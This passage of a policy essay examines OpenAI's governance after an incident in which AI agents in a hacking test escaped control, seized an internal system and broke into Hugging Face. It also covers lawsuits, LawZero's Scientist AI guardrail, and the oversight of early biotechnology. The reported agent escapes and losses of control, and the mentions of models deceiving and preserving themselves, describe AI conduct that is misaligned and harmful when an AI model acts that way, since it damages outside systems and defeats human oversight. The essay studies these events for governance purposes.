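OpenAI describes the incident as the product of a rare and unexpected combination of events. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. They also found previously unknown flaws in the software.

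Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, and California's lawsuit both call the hack foreseeable and avoidable. The dates mostly support them. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of one of its internal systems during a hacking test, and two days later it restarted the tests. In OpenAI's defence, it had fixed the flaws it knew of, and the agents escaped the second time through a different one. But OpenAI had just found a flaw it hadn't known about, so it had good reason to expect another.

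OpenAI should also get credit for openness. Most of the damaging facts critics cite come from its own reports, and it asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour and publish their own findings.

Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to a contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests, and says only OpenAI caught its problem early and then failed to fix it.

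### What the committee was entitled to review

The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, but that power did not help here because the model that caused most of the damage was never going to be released. OpenAI has not published the documents that determine whether the committee could have stopped a test.

The board could have reviewed the rules for testing, such as whether a dangerous test needs monitoring, who can stop it, and which incidents are reported to the board. It would be unreasonable to blame part-time directors for what the staff on call decided on 27 June, but it is fair to ask whether the directors had ever approved a rule for that situation.

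The decision to resume testing on 7 July is a more natural one for a committee. OpenAI had two days to consider it, the evidence was serious, and waiting another week would probably have done little harm compared with what followed.

No public evidence shows that anyone asked the SSC. Three days after the disclosure, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report adds that the repairs went through the company's usual safety governance, and describes the committee's role in general terms. Both statements concern what happened after the incident. If the leaders of the security response did not know about the message board in early July, the SSC very likely did not either.

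The duty to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions did not help much, because it binds directors, not staff. As far as OpenAI's account shows, staff made the important decisions, and the directors had not heard of the problem, so they had no chance to apply their duty to it.

OpenAI has tightened the rules for staff. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promises to specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The published plan includes no rule on when anyone must tell the SSC. A deadline would be easy to add and would close the gap that mattered most to the committee in July.

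### Part-time directors and shared seats

Such a rule would soon give the committee a lot to read. OpenAI has told California's investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Someone has to sort the trivial cases from the alarming ones, and the SSC's members are directors with other jobs.

The agreement entitles the nonprofit to staff from the company, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to oversight. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. The contract covering this support is secret, so the SSC may have help that outsiders cannot see. If that help comes from the company's employees, they are checking the work of the people who decide their pay.

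The company also disbanded its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks. *OpenAI Report Card*, another campaigners' review, dates this to just before the Hugging Face incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry of 16 August in a database of AI incidents, dates it to afterwards. If the OECD's order is correct, the team's closure cannot explain the incident. CTech reports that OpenAI says it spread the work among other groups to bring safety closer to model development. This may well improve daily practice, but the SSC no longer has one dedicated team to question about catastrophic risk.

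Until September, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, it announced two new directors for both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, financial companies that are large customers OpenAI features on its website. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

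About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A committee of the House of Representatives is investigating Altman's business interests. This makes it harder to rely on the directors' independence as a substitute for outside checks, though it doesn't prove that any director made a bad safety decision.

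Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, seven weeks before the agreement's deadline for appointing a second director who does not serve the company. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may be a public relations move. The timing is convenient, but the critics had asked for a director with expertise in overseeing safety, and Christiano has that expertise. Nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards, so he cannot outvote them, but he can ask questions that a banker would not think of.

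The nonprofit kept formal control throughout the year, although its stake probably shrank. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. If votes are proportional to stakes, the other shareholders would now need about 86% of their combined shares to remove a director, down from 90% when the restructuring closed.

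### What outsiders can check

In September, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 provisions of the agreement. It found that the company was clearly meeting five, such as keeping its headquarters in California, and presumed that it was meeting another eight. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the safety duty, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those.

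Even determined opponents of the restructuring did not identify a definite breach. But they had to presume that OpenAI had complied on eight points, because it publishes so little about them. Outsiders do not know, for example, how often its leaders meet the attorneys general or what they discuss.

The annual report on progress towards the mission was meant to help with this. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none seems to have appeared since. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October, so the report looks late, unless "annually" allows the company until the end of the year. The agreement does not specify how much the report must reveal, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a glossy account of its charitable grants. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions, when the SSC has used its powers, what OpenAI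 told the committee about each incident, and what staff and budget the committee has.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Investigations of OpenAI had begun before the incident. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The inquiry covers user safety, data practices and the protection of children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

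The Hugging Face attack brought several more:

| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| A group of state attorneys general | Wrote to OpenAI on 4 August | A joint letter |
| Alabama | Served a subpoena in August | State subpoena |
| California | Opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
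| Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October | Federal consumer protection law |
| Delaware | Served a subpoena, which became public on 2 November | State investigative subpoena |

The August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), stressed that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were loose. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported Alabama's subpoena three weeks later. California subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security and the risks its models pose, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

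*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports an inquiry that could turn out to be the most important for the agreement. Delaware law sets the duties of OpenAI's directors, so the state's attorney general is well placed to ask whether the directors neglected them.

So far only California has taken OpenAI to court over the incident. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators, but had made only 27 public. The unpublished cases may be minor, but according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give the details needed to find out. The Attorney General also complains that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

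OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The dispute over documents reflects badly on the agreement, whichever side is right. OpenAI's leaders were supposed to meet Bonta's office regularly. Yet 11 months into the agreement, the office had to subpoena OpenAI for details of its model security, so it had not learned enough from whatever meetings took place.

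The size of the fines depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the nonprofit and the company together would owe at most $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth $852 billion. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion for a million customers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

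The court order he seeks may matter more than the money. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public, which could mean binding conditions on how it tests its models. California did not obtain such conditions in 2025. The laws he is using also apply to companies that were never charities, so he could bring a similar case against Anthropic or Meta without any agreement.

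## LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory with government money

OpenAI started as a nonprofit but turned to investors when donations could not pay for enough computing power. LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Montreal, has a similar shortage and has turned to governments instead. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million.

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design, after seeing evidence that leading models deceive people and act to preserve themselves. The laboratory grew out of Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and started with just over 15 researchers. At the launch, LawZero (2025) said it had become a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety". By September 2026, governments had become by far its largest known funders.

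### The board

LawZero (2026) announced a board of six in January. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other members are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila; and Bengio. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate Global Advisory Council. Several of the seven had worked in government, but none joined as a government's representative.

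The board and council are meant to oversee strategy and keep LawZero to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. Bengio said in Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) that they would face decisions that were not just technical, such as whom to work with, how to share the research, and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination".

Four of the six directors have no obvious tie to the laboratory, which compares well with OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. But LawZero exists to pursue Bengio's research, and he is its co-president and scientific director, so the other directors might find it hard to overrule him. LawZero also gave the board and council the job of helping with fundraising. That is normal for a nonprofit, but it means the people who should limit funders' influence are also asking them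 for money.

### Who pays

The first donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. LawZero had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). By then it had also received a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025).

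This was enough for a research group but not for training large models. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, according to LawZero (2026).

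Canada and Germany announced their funding on 16 September. Canada's half is C$150 million, as Yoon reported in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (2026), and Germany's is €100 million. If a US dollar buys C$1.40, the US$35 million from donors is worth C$49 million, so the two governments would supply about 86% of the cash LawZero is known to have raised. However, the governments may end up paying less, because LawZero (2026) called the funding a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, wording that some headlines dropped.

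### What the governments get in return

Neither government appears to have published the terms. An AFP report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, quotes both ministers and the German digital ministry but mentions no board seats, reporting duties or power to approve LawZero's decisions. Such conditions may still exist, since agreements on public money usually require accounts and progress reports, and ministers seldom list these requirements when they announce a grant.

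Most of the known terms concern location. The German ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero plans an office in Berlin. LawZero will also set up computing infrastructure in Canada with two local data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. California similarly required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

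Both governments also have their own aims. In February they signed a declaration on AI that named safe-by-design research like LawZero's as a possible area for cooperation. On the same day they launched an alliance to strengthen "sovereign" AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Solomon said in September that the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

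The attorneys general of California and Delaware gave OpenAI no money, yet they obtained advance notice of major corporate changes, regular meetings, and a safety committee that can halt a release. Canada and Germany are paying for most of LawZero and have announced nothing comparable. A reasonable explanation is that LawZero is a research group and does not sell a powerful model to the public. That explanation will be less convincing if LawZero builds the capable agents it wants to develop later.

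### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's technical proposal is called Scientist AI. Today's models first learn to predict what a person would write, and then learn to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both stages teach unwanted goals. A model that imitates people can pick up their drive for self-preservation, and a model trained to earn good ratings can get them without doing what its users need.

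Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from what people have merely said. If it read many posts claiming that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that the writers hold a false belief. Bengio's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared the result to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains.

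Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail on other developers' AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio wants to later build agents from the same predictor by using it to predict which actions would achieve a goal safely.

Someone has to decide what probability of harm is high enough to stop an agent. Suppose an agent wants to delete old files from a hospital's server, and Scientist AI estimates a 0.4% chance that this would destroy patient records. If the limit is 1%, the agent goes ahead, but if it is 0.1%, the agent has to wait for a person to check. The stricter limit annoys customers by interrupting a lot of harmless work, while the looser one puts most of the risk on patients. A developer racing its competitors would be tempted to choose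 the looser limit even if the guardrail were free, so a law might need to regulate the limit.

### If the method is cheap

Bengio says that Scientist AI need not cost more than current methods, because developers could keep their neural networks, most of their training data and most of their techniques. He also thinks it might be more capable, since a model that represents cause and effect should perform better in unfamiliar situations. If he is right on both points, a developer would gain nothing by skipping Scientist AI, so cost would be no reason to require it by law.

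Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be spending heavily on a method that improved their models. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand his work, and conceded that this was partly because he had not yet published the mathematics.

A developer that is unsure may refuse to switch, even if switching would be profitable. Suppose that switching would gain it $30 million if Scientist AI works and lose it $70 million of business if Scientist AI fails. The developer should switch only if it is more than 70% confident of success. A company that is far behind has less to lose. If failure would cost it only $10 million, it needs to be only more than 25% confident. Wiblin suggested that such a company might be the one to switch, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither could name a candidate.

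Public funding can help by paying for evidence. LawZero plans to train small models with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing open models the same way. The mathematical guarantees would not hold for these, but the experiment could soon show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable. Good results would raise developers' confidence in the method and might encourage adoption more than fines would.

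Developers may not use a safety method everywhere they should, even if it costs little to run. OpenAI, for example, left monitors off before the Hugging Face attack. A short rule on when a guardrail must be running would therefore still be worthwhile.

Bengio's other reasons for public rules have little to do with cost:

| Danger | If Scientist AI works and is cheap | What a law would still have to do |
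|---|---|---|
| An AI causes harm of its own accord | Very unlikely, if developers meet the conditions of Bengio's proof | Make sure that developers use it properly |
| Someone uses an AI to cause harm | The guardrail could block some requests, but Bengio's guarantee does not cover this | Control access to the most dangerous abilities |
| Someone removes the guardrail | No protection | Control who can copy or alter the model |
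| A small group uses AI to take power | No protection, and a more capable AI could make it easier | Keep any one group from controlling the AI |

The second and third dangers create a problem for LawZero's mission. If it treats Scientist AI as a global public good and lets anyone download a capable agent, anyone can also remove the guardrail. Keeping the agent to itself would make LawZero one of the few organisations that control a powerful AI. It could perhaps publish the guardrail and the theory but restrict the agents, although a competent developer might work out how to build them from what was published.

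The risk of concentrated power also grows with the method's success. A Scientist AI that was no better than its rivals would give LawZero and its funders little power. If it was much better, developers would adopt it without a law, but the public would have more reason to care who controlled it.

Most urgently, Bengio wants developers to stop using untrustworthy AI systems to design the next generation, a practice he calls the "most crazy, dangerous bet". He wants this to happen before Scientist AI is ready, so that method cannot help, even if it later proves inexpensive. Stopping would also slow developers down, which is the usual argument for a binding rule.

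### Too late or too weak

According to 80,000 Hours, critics of Scientist AI doubt that it would be as sound in practice as in theory, and expect the leading companies to move too fast and spend too much for it to catch up. The funding gap supports their concern about spending. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, more than 500 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, and training a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio told Goldman in January that he was increasingly confident of finishing in "a reasonable number of years", before AI became powerful enough to cause terrible problems, but he gave no date.

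LawZero could supply a useful guardrail without matching the leading models in everything, since evaluating an action can be easier than coming up with it. But the guardrail has to be capable enough to do so, and a weak predictor might fail to flag an attack that relied on a previously unknown software flaw. Scientist AI is also supposed to estimate how reliable its answers are, so it could block any action it could not evaluate reliably. That would be safe, but it would stop the most advanced agents from doing the work that companies most want from them, so the companies would probably turn it off.

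The mathematical guarantee depends on the training meeting certain conditions, and a regulator would need a way to check whether a real model meets them. Without one, a law requiring Scientist AI would be like the law requiring seat belt interlocks, which went into cars before they worked reliably.

Bengio accepts that success is not guaranteed, but he argues that the danger is so great, and current methods so uncertain, that it would be foolish to try only one approach. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't justify governments delaying other rules while they wait for the results.

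### From several laboratories to one

In July 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, Bengio proposed a larger role for governments than they have in LawZero when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposed "several highly secure and decentralized laboratories operating under multilateral oversight" to develop defences against AI systems that had escaped control and against people who used AI as a weapon. Some of the work would be classified. Shared oversight was meant to reduce the risk of an arms race among governments or companies, and Bengio wanted investment comparable to that in the space programme.

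Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he trusts a coalition of countries more than a single government. He argued that a government with sole control of the most powerful AI could use it to watch its citizens, shape their opinions and defeat its opponents, and that elections might then be unable to remove it. If several countries share control, the others can resist one that turns bad. He wants the coalition, which would start with democracies, to promise to develop AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate other countries. He thinks countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia, along with the EU, could lead by specialising in safety.

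A coalition also has weaknesses. Countries that share control must agree before acting, which could take too long in an emergency, and each may assume that another is watching the laboratory. A group of democracies that pulled ahead in AI would also alarm the countries left out, whatever it had promised, and could start the race that Bengio hopes to prevent. He wants more research into how to check that countries keep their promises, partly so that rivals such as the United States and China could sign a treaty without trusting each other.

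LawZero is a modest version of the 2023 plan, with a single laboratory that will soon have offices in two countries. Canada and Germany share the cost, but the published arrangements leave oversight to a private board. LawZero has no partner laboratory of equal standing that could notice if it made a serious mistake. As far as is publicly known, the funding does not bind either government to any promise about how it will use the results.

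### Independence from governments and from industry

LawZero can be formally independent and still depend on its funders. If the figures above are right, losing one government's support would cost it 43% of its known cash funding, and losing both would cost it 86%. Two government funders are better than one, because neither alone can threaten to withdraw the whole sum. But Canada and Germany are allies with similar industrial aims, so they may well press LawZero for the same things.

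LawZero and the government could come into conflict even if both act in good faith. Suppose the guardrail works, and LawZero wants to give it to a Chinese developer whose agents could harm Canadians as easily as anyone else. Sharing it would fit LawZero's mission of providing a global public good. Ministers who paid for sovereign technology might object, especially since Solomon has described AI as foundational to "economic strength and national security". Because the terms are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a minister could stop the transfer.

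Without government money, LawZero would still depend on its other donors. NVIDIA, which donated computing resources, earns most of its money from the AI boom, and a slower AI race could hurt its sales. Philanthropists have their own views and can stop giving whenever they like. Public funding on this scale makes it easier for LawZero to refuse industry gifts that come with unwelcome expectations. Taxpayers can fairly ask for some control over what they pay for, so a grant should carry some reporting duties.

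How much pressure the governments can apply depends on the agreement, including who owns the results, whether LawZero may publish findings that embarrass its funders, and whether either government gets to use Scientist AI first. The payment schedule may matter most. A laboratory with five years of guaranteed payments can disagree with a minister more freely than one that must ask for renewal every year. The words "up to" suggest that at least some of the money depends on decisions the governments have yet to make.

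## How gene-splicing and embryo research came under public oversight

A government that pays for research can make safety rules a condition of the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has done this with genetic engineering grants since 1976, though Canada and Germany have published no such rules for LawZero. In Britain, by contrast, it has been a crime since 1991 to do research on human embryos without a licence, whoever pays for it.

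### Scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium, and called the result recombinant DNA. The technique could lead to bacteria that make insulin, but it might also accidentally make a harmless gut microbe infectious. Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The academy appointed a panel, which published its answer in July 1974.

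That letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Its signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique.

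Pausing was easier for these scientists than it would be for AI developers. Few laboratories could do the work, and none had a product to sell. A scientist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but no company would lose revenue. Two years later Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, after which a similar request would have been much harder to make.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

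| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Makes new organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful | Laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Could well make something that causes disease or upsets nature | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened microbes |
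| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened microbes |

The most original idea was to breed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. But the statement insisted that researchers test these strains rigorously before relying on them.

The scientists also thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

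### A condition of the grant

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They governed NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies then agreed to require researchers they funded to follow the same guidelines.

At the national level, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee drafted the rules and advised NIH's director, who made the final decision. In December 1978 NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. From then on, NIH had to publish any proposed change to the rules at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. Each institution also had its own biosafety committee to review experiments there.

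NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, so they did not bind companies that paid for their own research. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to close this gap, ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete ban pending a risk assessment. Two passed committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A weaker bill in 1980, which would have required companies only to notify the government, also failed.

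Johnson reports that most companies followed the guidelines anyway. Like the carmakers' braking agreement, this counts against the claim that nobody adopts a safety method without a law. But the companies complied while Congress was debating harsher rules, and the guidelines soon became cheaper to follow. NIH also had no power to check whether a company was keeping its word.

### Cambridge writes its own law

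In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and a local newspaper ran an exposé. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban scholar and a physician, and none had experience of biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

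The council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and banned the most hazardous class of experiment. Every institution's biosafety committee had to include a community member who had no ties to the institution and was approved by a city health board. A separate city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories.

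The fine for breaking the ordinance was $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, which would not have deterred a company with a valuable product. But the city could also close the laboratory. This was a more credible threat than stopping the American railroads, because closing one laboratory would have inconvenienced few people outside it.

The biotechnology industry took root in Cambridge soon after the ordinance passed, although strict local rules might be expected to drive companies away, as Koonin fears for AI. The historian Robin Scheffler, in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, adds that nearby towns copied the rules, and that the state's biotechnology trade group and property developers later asked for more of them. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance may have contributed little to the boom. But it did not prevent the boom, and companies that moved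 to Cambridge knew what the city would allow.

The arrival of industry started an argument about cost. When the council debated enforcement in 1981, Councillor Sandra Graham asked why the city should "pay for the profits of private industry", The Harvard Crimson reported in *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

### Loosening the rules

By 1978 NIH had found its guidelines stricter than necessary, but they contained no procedure for changing them. NIH added one that year and then relaxed the rules in steps. About 80% of experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In January 1980 NIH reduced the precautions required for many of these experiments and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted work with the strain from the guidelines.

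In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed with a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the national committee voted 17–3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Johnson writes that many people had come to believe the early estimates of risk were exaggerated. The scientists at Asilomar had said that this might happen and had planned for it, so the change of view does not show that the guidelines were a mistake. Starting with strict rules delayed some useful experiments by a few years, but starting with loose ones could have been much worse if the fears had been right, because a microbe can't be called back once it has spread.

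### Research that makes germs more dangerous

Gain-of-function research deliberately gives a germ dangerous new abilities, often to learn which natural changes could start a pandemic. US policy on it has changed abruptly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), institutions had prepared for a new federal policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

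Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed without a new policy. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is likely enough to have any of seven results. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

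Research that only might lead to one of these results can still get funding. The steps are:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project could fall under the policy, and the institution certifies the application.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category.
3. A single independent body, which the funding agencies set up, reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
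4. The agency decides, and the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

One weakness of the system is that it starts with the scientist's own judgment, although the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no danger. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years, a penalty few universities could ignore.

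Privately funded work is still mostly outside the policy. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. A university that receives federal money must look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year, but the policy does not forbid that work. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new statute.

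The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which is based in law and controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed germs and toxins. A Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025). The bill would create an independent board to review proposals for federal funding. Even if Congress passed it, it would leave open the gap for private research that Cambridge closed within its own borders half a century ago.

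Scientists' reactions to the new policy were mixed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Other experts worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak (Infection Control Today, 2026).

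Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition. Earlier policies relied on lists, which are easy to follow but soon go out of date. The new policy covers any biological agent if the consequences could be bad enough, so it can include dangers nobody has thought of, but scientists may not know whether it applies to their work. Of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 40 projects remain suspended until NIH issues detailed instructions. The policy's deadline for agencies to issue these is 120 days in one paragraph and 180 days in another.

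The policy also excludes most purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, unless it involves a foreign organisation on a government list. It applies once someone proposes to make the organism. That is a sensible limit for a biology funder, but it leaves AI models that could help with the design to other rules.

NIH is replacing the 1976 guidelines. Its August draft would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as altered DNA, and would let one member of a local committee approve some low-risk work (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to post all their accident reports on a public website. Compliance would still be a condition of funding.

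### Britain chooses a licence

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The technique produced embryos in laboratory dishes, and no British law dealt with research on them. The government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should be.

The Warnock report of 1984 recommended allowing embryo research under a statutory licensing body with strong representation from outside science and medicine. It also recommended making it a crime to do the research without a licence or to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around that age the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. After the streak appears, an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this stage as the beginning of an individual. Others on both sides of the argument found the limit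 arbitrary, but anyone could apply it by counting days.

Parliament took six years to pass a law. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme. Scientists had good reason to cooperate, because the alternative to regulation was a ban. In 1985 a bill to ban the research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote, but it ran out of time.

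The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Doctors and embryo researchers may not chair it, and they must make up fewer than half of its other members. Each research licence covers one project and lasts for up to three years. It names a "person responsible", who must by law ensure that staff are suitable and that the work stays within the licence. The act sets a maximum of two years in prison for using an embryo without a licence and ten years for keeping one beyond the time limit.

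### One application, from start to finish

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied for permission to edit the genes of human embryos. It was the first such request in the UK, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. Niakan already ran a licensed stem-cell project that used embryos donated by IVF patients, and she wanted to renew its licence and add CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. By disabling one gene at a time, she could learn which genes an embryo needs in its first days.

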